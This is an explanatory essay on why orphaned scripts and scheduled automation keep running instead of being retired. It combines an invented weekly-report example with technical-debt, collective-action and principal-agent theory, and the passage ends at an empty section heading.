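# Why unowned automation persists instead of being retired

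## What unowned automation is and what keeping it involves

Unowned automation is automation that stays in place, and often keeps running, when no current person or team takes responsibility for it. Automation here means any script, macro, bot, scheduled job, configuration rule or software agent that does a task without a person doing it each time. Organizations accumulate unowned automation without planning to. It is common enough that Microsoft's *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization* gives administrators step-by-step instructions for finding workflows that no longer have a valid owner in Power Automate, the company's product for automating office tasks.

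Organizations may keep unowned automation running because of incentives. Whoever automates a task gets most of the benefit, while the burden of maintaining the result is spread across other people. Another possible explanation is that old automation mostly survives because it is still useful. Choosing between these explanations requires being clear about what has lost its owner, what keeping it involves, and who bears the burden.

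### The weekly report

An analyst in a sales department spends every Monday morning copying figures from a database, adding them up and mailing a summary to a dozen managers. The analyst then writes a script that does all of this and schedules it for six o'clock each Monday, which frees up those mornings.

An afternoon is enough time to write a working script, but not much more. For analysts in the British civil service, the Government Analysis Function's *Reproducible Analytical Pipelines (RAP)* lists what should be added to an automated report once a basic version exists, including unit tests (small checks that each piece of code does its job), error handling, documentation, checks on incoming data, logs of each run and control over the outside software that the code relies on. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) describes the ideal as a process that another analyst could repeat using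 only the code, documentation and data. Our analyst's script can free up Mondays without any of these additions, because the analyst remembers whatever isn't written down. Skipping them isn't obviously wrong either, since the British health department's guidance for managers, DHSC's *Managing analytical code development*, calls for quality assurance in proportion to risk, and a summary of sales figures carries little risk.

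For a year or so the script needs hardly any attention. The managers come to expect their Monday mail, and one of them starts copying the total into a budget spreadsheet that the analyst has never heard of. That spreadsheet is now a dependency, meaning it will stop working, or work wrongly, if the report disappears.

Then the database team renames a column, or the mail server requires a new kind of login, and the analyst spends ten minutes repairing the script. This recurring work is upkeep, and outside changes make it necessary even if the script itself hasn't changed. For example, Microsoft's instructions for finding ownerless workflows include a script that loops through every workflow and looks up its owners. That script calls a software module that Microsoft deprecated in March 2024 and committed to keep working only through March 2025. The Government Analysis Function's *RAP it's all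 about the code* compares analytical code to any other tool for repeated use, which needs maintenance and preferably instructions for using it safely.

Two years later, the analyst changes jobs. If the script logs in with the analyst's personal account, it may fail when the company closes that account, and somebody will notice. If it uses a shared account, which is usually the tidier choice, it keeps running without an owner.

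Scripts can lose their owners in the main control room at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory. *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with accelerator staff, describes a norm among operators that whoever develops a script owns it and should maintain it. When that person leaves, nobody is sure who inherits the script. Scripts are occasionally abandoned as a result, and newer operators who don't know about them may write similar ones from scratch. The guide gives no count of abandoned scripts, so it doesn't show how common they are.

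Retiring automation means deliberately switching it off and removing its code, data, access rights and dependencies. For the weekly report, cancelling the Monday schedule takes a minute. It takes longer to ask the managers whether they read the mail, discover the budget spreadsheet, revoke the login, decide what to do with two years of saved reports, and delete the code. In a large company, this becomes a lot of work. Meta's *Automating product deprecation* (2023) describes engineers trying to identify every piece of code and data that belongs to a discontinued product, when another product may still be using some of the same tables.

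The alternative is that nobody does anything. Rajlich, Wilde and colleagues (2001), in *Software Cultures and Evolution*, divide the life of software into initial development, evolution, servicing (minor repairs only), phase-out and close-down. A system in phase-out is essentially frozen but still produces value. The weekly report has entered phase-out without anyone deciding that it should, and the longer it stays there, the less anybody knows about it. Rajlich and colleagues consider loss of expertise the main reason that software becomes hard to change. They examined a Fortran program from 1978 that processed its input in batches of 200 records, which was efficient on the mainframes of the day but needlessly complicated on a later PC. They suggest that an engineer who did not know the history might preserve the 200-record cycle in case it did something important.

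### Four conditions that look alike

The owner of a piece of automation is the person or team who is responsible for it and may change it or switch it off. A help desk that handles complaints about the weekly report but cannot change the script or switch it off does not own it. *Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook matches millions of files, database tables and configurations to people. It defines an owner as a set of people who take responsibility for an asset, and the asset is unowned if the set is empty. It also covers ownership health, meaning whether the owner on record is the most suitable one.

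With an owner so defined, it becomes easier to keep apart several things that discussions of "legacy" software tend to lump together.

A company's twenty-year-old payroll system may be slow and unpopular, but it has an owner, a finance team that answers for it and could replace it. Case studies of retirement are largely about systems like this. *Intensifying to cease* (Mehrizi, Modol and Nezhad, 2019) follows four software firms as they replaced the technology under their own products. It uses the word discontinuance to mean that an organization stops using a system, which is a little narrower than retirement because the code and data might remain. Such studies can show how hard removal is when managers want it, but they can show only indirectly what happens when nobody is in a position to want it.

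The weekly report is different after the analyst leaves, because it still runs but no longer has an owner. The closest thing to a count of such automation comes from company records of staff departures, orphaned workflows and leftover accounts.

Suppose the script contains a block that formats figures for a regional office that has since closed. The block never runs, so it is dead code, but a file full of dead code may still have an attentive owner. The big deletion programs at software companies measure dead code. At Google, Norman (2023) explains, internal programs leave a log entry whenever they run, and an automated system proposes deleting those that have not run for a long time. Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) describes a similar system that combines a map of which code refers to which with logs of actual use. Feature flags are switches that turn a piece of behavior on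 or off, and Uber's tool removes code left behind by stale flags, whose values no longer change. Uber's *Introducing Piranha* points out that such code can still run unexpectedly, for example after an error in the system that manages the flags. Figures on deleted code are good evidence about dead code but weak evidence about automation that runs for nobody, because that automation still runs. The weekly report would leave a fresh log entry every Monday even if no manager opened the email.

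Unowned automation is hardest to detect when its registered owner knows nothing about it. Suppose the IT department asks the analyst's former manager to accept the script, and the manager clicks "yes" and forgets it. The record is complete, but the script is still unowned in this report's sense because nobody has taken responsibility for it. Microsoft's check for orphaned workflows would not flag it, because the check only requires at least one owner or co-owner who still exists in the company directory. To detect such cases, researchers have to compare the register with what people do. *Automated Code Review Assignments* (2025) makes a similar comparison for CODEOWNERS files, which designate reviewers for particular files in projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Designated owners took part in some of the proposed changes to their files, and the median project listed a single individual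 owner. Taking part in a review is only an indirect measure of understanding the code.

Experiments on whether people add, postpone or delete things test mental habits that might produce these conditions, not the conditions themselves. Developer surveys about time lost to bad code mostly concern code that somebody is still working on.

These distinctions have practical consequences. At Fermilab, Hill and colleagues propose tracking scripts that have no owner or have gone unused for, say, six months, and decommissioning them automatically. Taken literally, this rule would delete a report that has no owner even if a dozen people read it every week.

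### Technical debt, and who repays it

Programmers use the term "technical debt" for putting off work in a way that makes more work later. Ward Cunningham, an American programmer, introduced the idea in a 1992 report to OOPSLA, a conference on object-oriented programming. Cutter Consortium's profile *Ward Cunningham* quotes the report: "Shipping first time code is like going into debt." Cunningham wrote that a little debt speeds development if a rewrite soon pays it back, and that time spent on the not-quite-right code in the meantime is the interest.

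Cunningham first used the debt metaphor to explain to a boss why a team building financial software kept reworking a program that already ran. Cunningham later said in *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor* that the team's understanding of the subject had moved ahead of the program. That gap was the debt, and it slowed everyone down until they rewrote the program to match their understanding. Cunningham never meant the metaphor as permission to write bad code and tidy up later.

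People still came to use the term "technical debt" more broadly. Eric Allman's *Managing Technical Debt* applies it to skipped documentation, missing tests, postponed hardware upgrades and parts of a system that only one person understands. By that definition, the weekly report had technical debt from the day it was created.

The current reference definition of technical debt is tighter. *Reframing Technical Debt* (Avgeriou, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2025), a manifesto from a research workshop, adopted unchanged the wording of a 2016 seminar, which defined technical debt as choices in a system's design or code that help in the short run but make later changes "more costly or impossible". Technical debt affects only a system's internal qualities, chiefly how easily people can maintain and extend it. The principal is what a better solution would cost now. The interest is the extra cost a project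 bears meanwhile through slower work, new defects and lost quality. Interest stops when someone resolves the debt or when circumstances make it irrelevant, for instance because nobody touches the code any more. The manifesto applies all this equally to AI-generated code.

Under this definition, the interest on unowned automation may be close to zero, because nobody edits the weekly report and so its missing documentation slows nobody down. But Norman notes that even code that never runs takes up effort, because automated systems keep testing it and engineers have to convert it during company-wide updates. And if a renamed column makes the Monday total wrong, the manager who budgets from it bears a loss unrelated to how maintainable the script is. Technical debt therefore covers only part of the burden of unowned automation, and perhaps not the larger part. Avgeriou and colleagues themselves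 warn against applying the term to everything that harms a software project.

The loan metaphor also fails on the question of who repays the debt. A borrower normally has to repay the loan, and the lender sends reminders. Technical debt has no such lender, and *Managing Technical Debt* observes that the person who takes it on can usually shift the costs to other people. Employers reward developers for speed, and a developer may have moved to another project or company before the problems appear. Maintainers, operations staff, help desks and customers then have to deal with them. In our case, the analyst saved perhaps two days by not documenting the script, and three years later someone else has to work out why the totals look strange. This is an external cost, meaning one that falls on people who did not make the decision that caused it.

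Allman concedes that most technical debt never needs full repayment, and that there is no point in fixing a problem when the interest is less than the cost of the fix.

### The claim and its rival

According to the incentive explanation, the builder of a piece of automation gets most of the benefit, while the work of documenting, testing, maintaining and removing it is spread in small amounts across many other people. No single person therefore gains enough from switching it off to go to the trouble, even where the organization as a whole would be better off without it. This condition matters because leaving automation alone is sensible when it isn't worth removing.

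The rival explanation is that organizations keep old automation because it is still worth keeping, either because its output is valuable or because removing it would cost and risk more than it saved. *Legacy systems: coping with success* (Bennett, 1995) describes such systems as vital to organizations that don't know how to cope with them. *Impediments to Information Systems Replacement* (Furneaux and Wade, 2017) explains the survival of obsolete systems by the risks of replacing them. Allman gives an example in which the chief information officer of the University of California, Berkeley, declined to spend a million dollars upgrading a mail system that had twelve months left to run. Disks failed in November 2011 and the system went down. Allman treats the decision as a bet that the officer made knowingly, lost, and took responsibility for.

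These examples mostly concern large systems with owners, so the rival explanation applies less directly to a forgotten script. It still applies, because a script that costs almost nothing to run is worth keeping if it provides even a little value, whether or not anyone has compared the two.

Both explanations predict that old automation will accumulate, so its accumulation doesn't favor either. Whether anyone uses it is better evidence. The rival explanation is much stronger if most ownerless reports have readers, but if most go unread, it can rest only on the difficulty of removing them. Logs of who reads the reports would settle this far better than logs of when they run. It would also help to know how often people ask for something back after it is removed.

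Comparing owned and unowned automation of similar usefulness would test the incentive explanation more directly, because that explanation predicts that the owned automation will be retired sooner. But knowledge tends to leave with the owner, which complicates the comparison. Operators at Fermilab who rebuild a script that already exists are clearly not keeping the old one for its value, though ignorance explains that just as well as incentives do.

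The most telling evidence would be how the number of removals changes when someone else starts paying for them. Google's *Large-Scale Changes*, a chapter on updating code across the whole company, recommends giving the job of removing an old system to a funded team with a stake in seeing it gone. It describes the expense as "internalizing the externalities", meaning that the organization openly pays a cost it had been leaving to scattered engineers. If removals rise after such a change, incentives were probably part of what held them back, but perhaps only part, because a specialist team also does the work more cheaply, and cheaper removal should lead to more of it under either explanation. A clean test would move the cost to a different budget without changing its size, whereas Google's arrangement changes both.

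## Theory: why the builder gains and others pay

Moving a cost from one budget to another can change behavior only if the decision-maker had been ignoring that cost. A small model shows which costs a builder is likely to ignore.

Let g be the hours that a piece of automation saves its builder, and c the hours it takes to build. A builder who thinks only of their own time automates when g > c. The organization's total also includes any hours the automation saves other people (G), the hours spent on upkeep (U), and the hours it will eventually take to remove it (R). The automation saves the organization time overall only if g + G > c + U + R.

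The builder's sum leaves out other people's gains (G), upkeep (U) and removal (R). As a result, builders automate too little when G is larger than U and R together, and too much when it is smaller. For example, an analyst may never write a script that would save colleagues a day a week, because it would save the analyst nothing. The model therefore predicts that builders will neglect whatever mainly benefits other people, including documentation and removal, but not that organizations will have too many scripts.

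### The weekly report in hours

All the numbers in this example are invented. They show how costs can divide, and say nothing about how large such costs usually are.

Suppose the analyst's script takes 10 hours to build, including fixes in the first few weeks, and saves 4 hours every Monday. The analyst recovers that time in two and a half weeks. After two years the script has saved 416 hours, which also benefits the organization, since it pays for the analyst's time.

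Documentation and tests would take another 12 hours. Say they would save the analyst 2 hours of deciphering old code and save a successor 30. The organization would save 32 hours for 12 hours of work, but the analyst would do all 12 and save only 2. A self-interested builder does this work only when they expect to receive more than 12/32 of the benefit, or about 38%. Somebody who plans to maintain the script for ten years might expect that much, but somebody hoping for a promotion next spring won't. Builders who discount the future heavily will write even fewer tests and less documentation, though the argument doesn't depend on impatience.

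In practice the analyst will probably write something, because the first half hour of notes helps the analyst too. But the analyst won't explain why the script leaves out refunds, because they already know. The model therefore predicts that the analyst is more likely to write thin documentation for their own use than none at all.

After the analyst leaves, most managers get their figures elsewhere, and the script saves one of them an hour a week. But 20 people each lose 6 minutes a week, or 2 hours in total, opening the email, comparing its total with a different one from another system, or answering questions about the mismatch. Over a year, the script saves 52 hours and wastes 104, so the organization loses 52 hours overall. Each of the 20 loses only 5.2 hours a year, so anyone who would need longer than that to get rid of the report would not make up the time within a year.

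At 52 hours a year, the losses would take nearly eight years to cancel what the script saved in its first two. Building it was right, and it may well be a success over its whole life, but the organization could still avoid these yearly losses.

### Twenty people and six minutes

The people who bear these burdens don't bargain with the builder to reduce them because bargaining is either impossible or takes too much time. A successor who stood to save 30 hours could offer the analyst 15 hours of help in exchange for the documentation, and both would gain, but nobody knows who the successor will be. The 20 recipients already exist, but a deal among them would take more of their time than the report does. Bargaining costs are central to the work of the economist Ronald Coase. Econlib's *Ronald H. Coase* summarizes his explanation that people form firms because using markets is costly, and that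 they would otherwise trade with each other at arm's length. Firms save people from haggling over every task, but as a side effect, colleagues don't bargain over the small burdens they impose on each other.

The economist Mancur Olson's work explains why the 20 recipients are unlikely to act together either. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that people with a common interest won't necessarily pursue it, even if they are all rational and agree on the goal. Each person gets the benefit whether or not they helped to bring it about, so each has reason to leave the work to somebody else. *Collective action*, a dictionary article (Olson, 2008), gives the example of a group of ten identical members, where anyone who acts alone gets a tenth of the benefit. Similarly, a recipient who got the weekly report cancelled would do all the work and receive a twentieth of the time saved.

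Olson distinguished groups by whether members notice each other's contributions, which depends on the group's size and on what members can see. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains enough to make doing the whole job alone worthwhile, so the job will probably get done. In an "intermediate" group, no one gains that much, but members notice who is helping, and the job may or may not get done. In a "latent" group, nobody notices who is helping, and people contribute only if they face "selective incentives", which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether the individual contributed.

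Twenty colleagues who share a corridor and complain about the Monday mail over lunch are an intermediate group, but the same losses spread over a dozen offices, with the list of recipients hidden, would make them a latent one. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that a much smaller subgroup may gain even if only its own members contribute. Three recipients could together spend 15 hours removing the report and still be ahead within a year, if they could find each other and agree on who does what.

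The manager who still uses the report would lose 52 hours a year if it disappeared, ten times what any of the others would gain, and can object without anyone's help. People often call this pattern concentrated benefits and diffuse costs. Olson used it to explain how a small industry can win a tariff or a tax loophole that leaves most of the population worse off.

But a company, unlike a crowd of taxpayers, has bosses. Olson acknowledged that a group already organized for some other purpose has done the work of organizing, and that coercion can get a large group to act. A department head in charge of all 21 people could add up the hours and cancel the report with one message. Olson's argument therefore explains why the recipients don't act, but the department head's inaction needs a different explanation, the simplest being that the department head doesn't know about the problem.

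### What a manager can't see

Economists study this kind of ignorance with principal-agent models, in which one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose effort is partly hidden. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered agents with several duties, only some of which the principal can measure. Their examples include a production worker who has to turn out goods and also take care of the machine, and a teacher who has to teach both basic skills, which tests measure, and curiosity, which they don't.

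If an hour of effort is equally tiring on either duty, the agent will put every extra hour into the one that pays more, and will divide the hours only if both pay the same. A principal who can't measure care of the machine can't reward it, so to get any care, the principal has to cut the reward for output to zero as well and pay a flat wage. This works because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus and, within that limit, will divide their time as the principal asks.

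An organization that praises analysts for hours saved but doesn't measure documentation should expect many hours saved and little documentation. That prediction carries over directly, but the flat-wage remedy doesn't, because the analyst's main reward for the script was a free Monday morning, which no manager gave or can easily take away. An analyst on a fixed salary with no bonus still has a strong incentive to automate first and document later.

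Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider handing the asset to the agent. An agent who owns the machine bears the loss if it wears out, so the principal can pay well for output without giving the agent a reason to ruin the machine. In their fast-food example, franchisees, who owned the returns from their restaurants, paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit. The equivalent for software is a rule that whoever builds a thing also runs it and handles complaints about it, which works for as long as the builder stays.

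A third remedy is to split the job, so that one person produces and another does the upkeep. Many software companies do this, but *Managing Technical Debt* criticizes the practice because the best programmers build a system and then hand it to lower-paid maintainers, whose job is often much harder. This criticism conflicts less than it seems to with the advice of Holmstrom and Milgrom, who recommend a split where upkeep can be separated from use, as with oiling a machine. The analyst's case is different because only the analyst knows why refunds were left out, and a maintainer hired later can't supply the reason.

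Robert Austin's *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001) uses an agency model to study hidden shortcuts. Two developers report to the same manager. Each faces an impossible deadline with probability p, and must then either admit to being late or take a shortcut that the manager can't detect. A developer who admits to being late suffers a career penalty C if the other appears to be on time. A single shortcut harms both developers by Q, because poor software reflects on everyone.

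If the colleague is honest, an honest developer looks bad only when the colleague's deadline was realistic, which has probability 1 − p. The expected loss from honesty is then (1 − p)C and the loss from a shortcut is Q, so honesty is worthwhile once p reaches 1 − Q/C. Oddly, this implies that managers can reduce shortcuts by making impossible deadlines so common that lateness carries no stigma. Basten, Müller and colleagues (2021) tested this on students at a German university in *Impact of time pressure on software quality*, with payoffs of Q = 2 and C = 4, which put the threshold at one half. Shortcuts dropped when impossible deadlines were frequent enough, but only at a probability above one half. This is understandable because mutual cheating is also stable above the threshold, so each player has to trust the other to be honest.

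Students playing for a few euros tell us little about how often professionals cut corners. Austin assumes that managers struggle to trace a failure to whoever caused it, and that assumption matters more for unowned automation. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001), a press release from a society for operations research, recounts one of Austin's cases. A team that was late with software for a new factory chose a shortcut that they knew would eventually crash the system, but only after their role had become less obvious. A few months later the shortcut shut the plant down, which cost more than a delay would have.

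Unlike those developers, most builders probably don't know what they are doing. *Managing Technical Debt* notes that programmers who have rarely maintained mature code may not realize that they are creating a problem, and that the problem is almost invisible at first. Changing jobs then prevents them from finding out. An analyst who leaves after two years never meets the successor who is puzzled by the scripts, and takes the same habits to the next employer, along with a record of scripts that always worked.

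### Charging the cost back

If builders ignore costs that fall on others, a manager could charge them for those costs. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Ronald Coase* (2023) describes Coase's contrast between markets, where prices coordinate what people do, and firms, where hierarchy and planning coordinate it. Such a chargeback would use a price within a firm.

The manager can set that price only if they know that the automation exists and which team it came from. The charge has to go to a team, or at least to a budget that will remain after the builder leaves, because a charge due in three years won't influence an analyst who expects to leave in two. A team leader who expects to pay it has a reason to ask about documentation now.

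The manager also has to measure what the automation uses. Computer time is easy to measure because it is already metered, but six minutes of somebody's attention is hard to measure. If each of the 20 recipients spent two minutes a week recording the time they lost, the recording would take about 35 hours a year to detect a net loss of 52 hours. Chargebacks therefore suit resource use that is large or already metered, and the time lost to the weekly report is small and unmetered.

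More than one team can be responsible for a failure. When the database team renames a column and the report breaks, the analyst could have written a sturdier script, but the database team could have sent a warning. Charging the analyst for everything would leave the database team free to rename columns without warning. The charge should fall on whichever side could have prevented the problem more easily, and a manager needs to understand both systems to judge that. The manager should also credit the analyst for benefits to other people. A charge that includes the recipients' lost minutes but omits the hour saved by a manager who uses the report would discourage useful automation too.

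Setting a condition is often easier than setting a price. The manager could refuse to let a script run on company machines until a second person has rerun it from the documentation alone. The manager has to check this only once, while the builder is still around. Holmstrom and Milgrom give a general reason to expect such rules: when performance is hard to assess, restricting what people may do can substitute for rewarding what they achieve. But some useful scripts will never get written under such a rule. A flat 12-hour requirement more than doubles the time a 10-hour script takes, even if nobody will need the script next month.

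One company tried something close to a chargeback, with points instead of money. *Gamification* (2018) describes Themis, a tool that scored developers for the flaws they added to code and the flaws they fixed. All the developers and managers interviewed said it helped reduce existing technical debt, and five of eight developers followed its suggestions on what to fix first at least once a week. But managers had to adapt the rules to their project and switched one rule off. Developers also lost points for deliberate shortcuts, even sensible ones. The proposed solutions were to wait for the next periodic reset of the scores or have a manager cancel the penalty. One manager thought that experienced developers, who cared most about avoiding debt, did not benefit from the tool.

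One of the developers regretted that anyone would need points for writing decent code, which is evidence against a model in which people act only out of self-interest. Some people write decent code because they think they should. A scheme that rewards such work may add little where professional pride is already strong.

Penalties seem to be rare in any case. In *Carrot and Stick approaches when managing Technical Debt*, Besker, Martini and Bosch surveyed 258 participants and interviewed 32 practitioners about four ways that managers might deal with technical debt. They found that managers used only encouragement to any extent. Their paper *The use of incentives to promote technical debt management* links encouragement to lower debt and recommends that managers also set aside time and resources for repairs. A survey like this can't rule out that well-run teams have both encouraging managers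 and cleaner code. But the advice about time fits the model. If the organization gives the analyst 12 hours for documentation, the analyst no longer has to give up a free Monday to write it, and the manager doesn't have to measure anybody's losses.

### When a shortcut is the right choice

The 12 hours of documentation may not be worth the time for the organization. In the report's first week, nobody knows whether the managers will want it, and if they don't, the documentation is wasted.

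Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari (2026), in *Strategic Technical Debt*, build a theory on this uncertainty. They treat a deliberate shortcut as a call option, which is a right to buy something later at a set price with no obligation to do so. The builder pays little now, and pays for the repair only if the product turns out to be worth keeping. In their simplest model, the quick version is the better choice when

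E > δ × [pD + (1 − p)S].

Here E is the extra cost of building properly now, D is the cost of repairing the quick version later, and p is the chance that the idea works. S is how much more of the well-built version could be reused if the idea fails, and δ discounts later costs.

In this example, E is the 12 hours, and documenting the script a year later would take 20 because the analyst will have forgotten the details. If we ignore δ and S for now, the shortcut is right when 12 > 20p, which means the report has less than a 60% chance of surviving. If the report doesn't survive but its tests would save 6 hours on the analyst's next script, the limit falls to 43%. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari stress this saving because it contradicts the folk rule that the least certain projects justify the most shortcuts. If a failed project leads to a similar one, and enough of the careful work carries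 over, building properly can be best even when success is very unlikely.

Their fuller model follows a new venture through a series of experiments. After each one, the venture updates q, its estimated probability that the product will succeed, and then gives up, runs another experiment (a quick one that adds debt, or a careful one that doesn't), or commits. Committing brings in V if the product works, but the venture must spend K to launch and pay off all its accumulated debt D, so the expected value of committing is qV − K − D. The venture breaks even at q = (K + D)/V, which rises with D. It needs a higher q than this to commit, because committing gives up the chance to learn from another experiment.

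Each shortcut thus raises the evidence that a venture needs before it should commit. In the paper's numerical illustration, a venture with no debt should commit once it is about 57% confident of success, and one at the top of the debt range needs 88%. Shortcuts still seem to add little work while success is doubtful. When the venture is 30% confident, an hour of promised repair work is equivalent to about 0.23 hours of work today, mostly because the venture will probably never have to do it. The authors prove that the confidence threshold can't fall as debt grows, and it rose with debt in all 91 variants of an independent sensitivity check. But they chose the parameters rather than estimating them from data, so the particular percentages shouldn't guide anybody's decisions.

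The argument covers only shortcuts whose burden disappears if the project does. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari call a shortcut toxic if it causes problems in the meantime, whether or not the project survives, like an unpatched security hole. By this definition, writing a shared password into the script for a trial report is toxic, but skipping the documentation is not. They also accept that in mature systems, which will almost certainly survive, debt should be counted in full.

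Their venture has one decision-maker, who takes the shortcut and later bears the consequences, whereas the analyst may leave first. Suppose the report is certain to survive, and the analyst has an even chance of having left by the time somebody has to document it. The organization should spend the 12 hours documenting it now to avoid 20 hours of work later. The analyst expects to do only 10 of those 20 hours, and so skips the documentation. If the report had less than a 60% chance of survival, the organization would skip it too, so a missing manual is poor evidence of bad incentives. Better evidence would be whether repairs happen once a trial has clearly succeeded, when an organization acting in its own interest would make them and a builder acting alone might not. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari know of no repository study that has measured whether repairs cluster at that point.

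Internal automation may have no such point. Nobody committed to the weekly report; it began as a trial, and then a manager linked a budget to it. The paper's remedy is to reconsider a shortcut when the first outside dependency appears, but that again requires somebody to notice that the budget spreadsheet depends on the report.

If AI tools speed up programming and reduce the 12 hours to one, E shrinks and the case for skipping documentation weakens. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari draw this conclusion, but they also expect AI-assisted teams to accumulate shortcuts that nobody has classified as harmless or toxic.

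The model assumes that a venture that gives up pays nothing and all its debts vanish. This assumption fits unowned automation especially badly, because a failed report keeps its schedule, login and saved files, and it takes up six minutes of people's time a week until somebody makes the effort to remove it.

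## Theory: why nobody switches it off later

Removing the weekly report is a separate decision from building it, and different people usually face it years later. By then the analyst's 10 hours can't be recovered either way, so they no longer matter. The choice depends on how much trouble the report will cause if it stays and how much trouble it would be to remove.

To retire an unowned script, somebody has to find out what it does and what depends on it, remove it, and take the blame if something breaks. The risk of blame may matter most to the person deciding, even though it takes no working time.

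Leaving blame aside for now, let L be the hours that the organization loses each year by keeping the automation, and T the number of years it would otherwise stay. Let I be the hours of investigation and removal, q the chance that removal causes a serious failure, and F the hours that such a failure costs. Removal saves the organization time if

L × T > I + q × F.

### Six months or five years

The weekly report takes up 52 hours of the organization's time a year. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that removing it takes 15 hours, nearly all of them spent reading the script and asking people what they use it for. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance of missing something important, and that fixing the resulting failure would take 200 hours. The expected repair time is 10 hours, so the expected total is 25 hours, which the organization recovers in about half a year.

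Each of the 20 affected employees saves only 5.2 hours a year. An employee who put in all the time required would need almost five years to get it back, and might well have changed jobs by then. With the risk of failure included, it takes the combined savings of five employees, rather than three, to exceed the time spent within a year.

Any recipient can set up a mail filter in a minute and never see the report again. Once the people most annoyed by it have done this, they have no reason to press for its removal. It would be better to mail the report only to the manager who uses it, but nobody left has permission to change the script.

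If the chance of failure rises to 40%, removing the report uses an expected 95 hours, which the organization needs about 22 months to recover and a single recipient more than 18 years. Suppose the company plans to replace the sales database in 18 months, which will end the report anyway. Removing the report now would save only 78 hours by then, so keeping it is better for the organization, for each recipient, and for the manager who reads it. Over those 18 months, removal is worthwhile for the organization only if the chance of failure is below about 32%.

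An outsider couldn't tell the 5% case from the 40% case, because both look like an old report that few people read and nobody removes.

The case for keeping the report at 40% also assumes that keeping it avoids the failure. Google's chapter on deprecation, the orderly removal of obsolete systems, lists three options for any existing system: support it, remove it carefully, or let it run until an outside event breaks it. If the new database stops the report and a budget depends on it, the 200-hour failure happens in 18 months instead of today. Keeping the report avoids the failure only if someone on the database project finds the dependency first or the budget stops using the report before then.

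### Dependencies that nobody declared

Both the 15 hours and the chance of failure depend largely on how hard it is to find out who uses the output. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015), is an early account of this problem in machine learning. It describes "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's predictions without the knowledge of the team that runs the model. This happens when a model writes its predictions to files or logs that other teams can read, and engineers in a hurry take whatever signal is most convenient. The manager who copied the Monday total into a budget spreadsheet did the same thing.

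Programmers have good tools for tracing which code calls which, but Sculley and colleagues point out that tools for tracing who uses which data are much rarer. They give the example of a company that changes its product numbers but leaves both the old and new numbers in the data that a model uses. The model keeps relying on the old numbers for some older products. A year later, somebody reasonably deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, which causes problems for the model's maintainers.

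The model in this example never needed the old numbers, so careless removal can cause a failure even when the dependency has no value. Sculley and colleagues use the example to illustrate inputs that a team could remove without harm, and they recommend finding such inputs by regularly testing a model with each input left out. If people ask for a piece of automation back, something must have depended on it, but the easiest response may be to change whatever depended on it.

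Google engineers call a more general version of the problem Hyrum's Law. The more users a system has, the more likely some of them are to use it in ways nobody foresaw. Google's *Simplicity* makes the stronger claim that users eventually depend on every aspect of a system's behavior. Widely used automation is therefore the riskiest to remove, but it is also more likely to be worth keeping. The incentive explanation is most likely to hold for small, obscure scripts.

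*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects to calling such dependencies a debt, because that implies that a team could pay everything off. It treats them as a permanent feature of applied machine learning. If so, no investigation can reduce the chance of failure to zero, and an organization that waits for certainty will never remove anything. It can still lower that chance, for instance with the access restrictions that Sculley and colleagues recommend, which force anyone who wants the data to ask for it.

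Keeping old code can also cause failures, a risk that people who list the dangers of removal tend to leave out. Sculley and colleagues mention Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. If the weekly report has a 5% chance each year of misleading somebody into a 200-hour mistake, the expected time lost by keeping it rises from 52 hours a year to 62.

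### Blame for breaking things

Suppose the IT department gives a technician 15 paid hours to remove the report. The technician no longer has to use their own time, but still has a 5% chance of being blamed for breaking the budget.

According to Google's chapter, the final removal of a system is often the step that outsiders notice least, because a team that has done its job well has already moved every user elsewhere. The cost of a removal team also shows up in the budget, whereas the cost of letting an old system run is hard to observe.

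Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, examined the wider problem in more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked. Managers under pressure for output cut back on maintenance and improvement, and at first this seemed to work, because equipment and procedures take time to deteriorate. A manager at an electronics plant recalled that supervisors never had time for preventive maintenance because they spent it all keeping the line going. The neglect then left supervisors with even less time. These cases fit the idea that prevention earns little credit, but they don't separate its effect from that of deadlines and slow payoffs, which could produce the same neglect even in a company that praised prevention.

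People are easier to blame for a failure that soon follows their decision. If the budget breaks the morning after the technician cancels the report, everybody can guess why. But if the report keeps running and distorts the budget for three years, nobody can point to the day it went wrong, and the analyst who wrote the report has left. Robert Austin's model of hidden shortcuts relied on managers being unable to trace a failure to whoever caused it, whereas a failed removal is very easy to trace.

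Let k be the credit the technician expects for a successful removal and B the blame for a failed one, both measured in whatever the technician cares about. If we ignore the small chance of missing out on the credit, the technician is willing to go ahead when k > q × B, where q is the chance of failure. At a 5% chance of failure, the credit must be worth more than a twentieth of the blame. If success earns no credit, any chance of failure is enough to stop a self-interested technician, even though the organization would gain 27 hours in the first year.

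We can't tell from this reasoning how harshly organizations punish failed removals, and some may hardly punish them at all. Where the punishment is harsh, paying for the hours won't be enough. Sculley and colleagues want teams to reward deleting model inputs as much as they reward making models more accurate, which would raise k. A bonus for each deleted script would go too far, because the technician would collect the bonus while other people suffered the failures, as they do when automation is built carelessly.

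Google's chapter also reports that engineers occasionally resist a deletion because they like the code. This better explains why old systems persist while their builders are still around than why a script persists after its builder has left.

### The value of waiting

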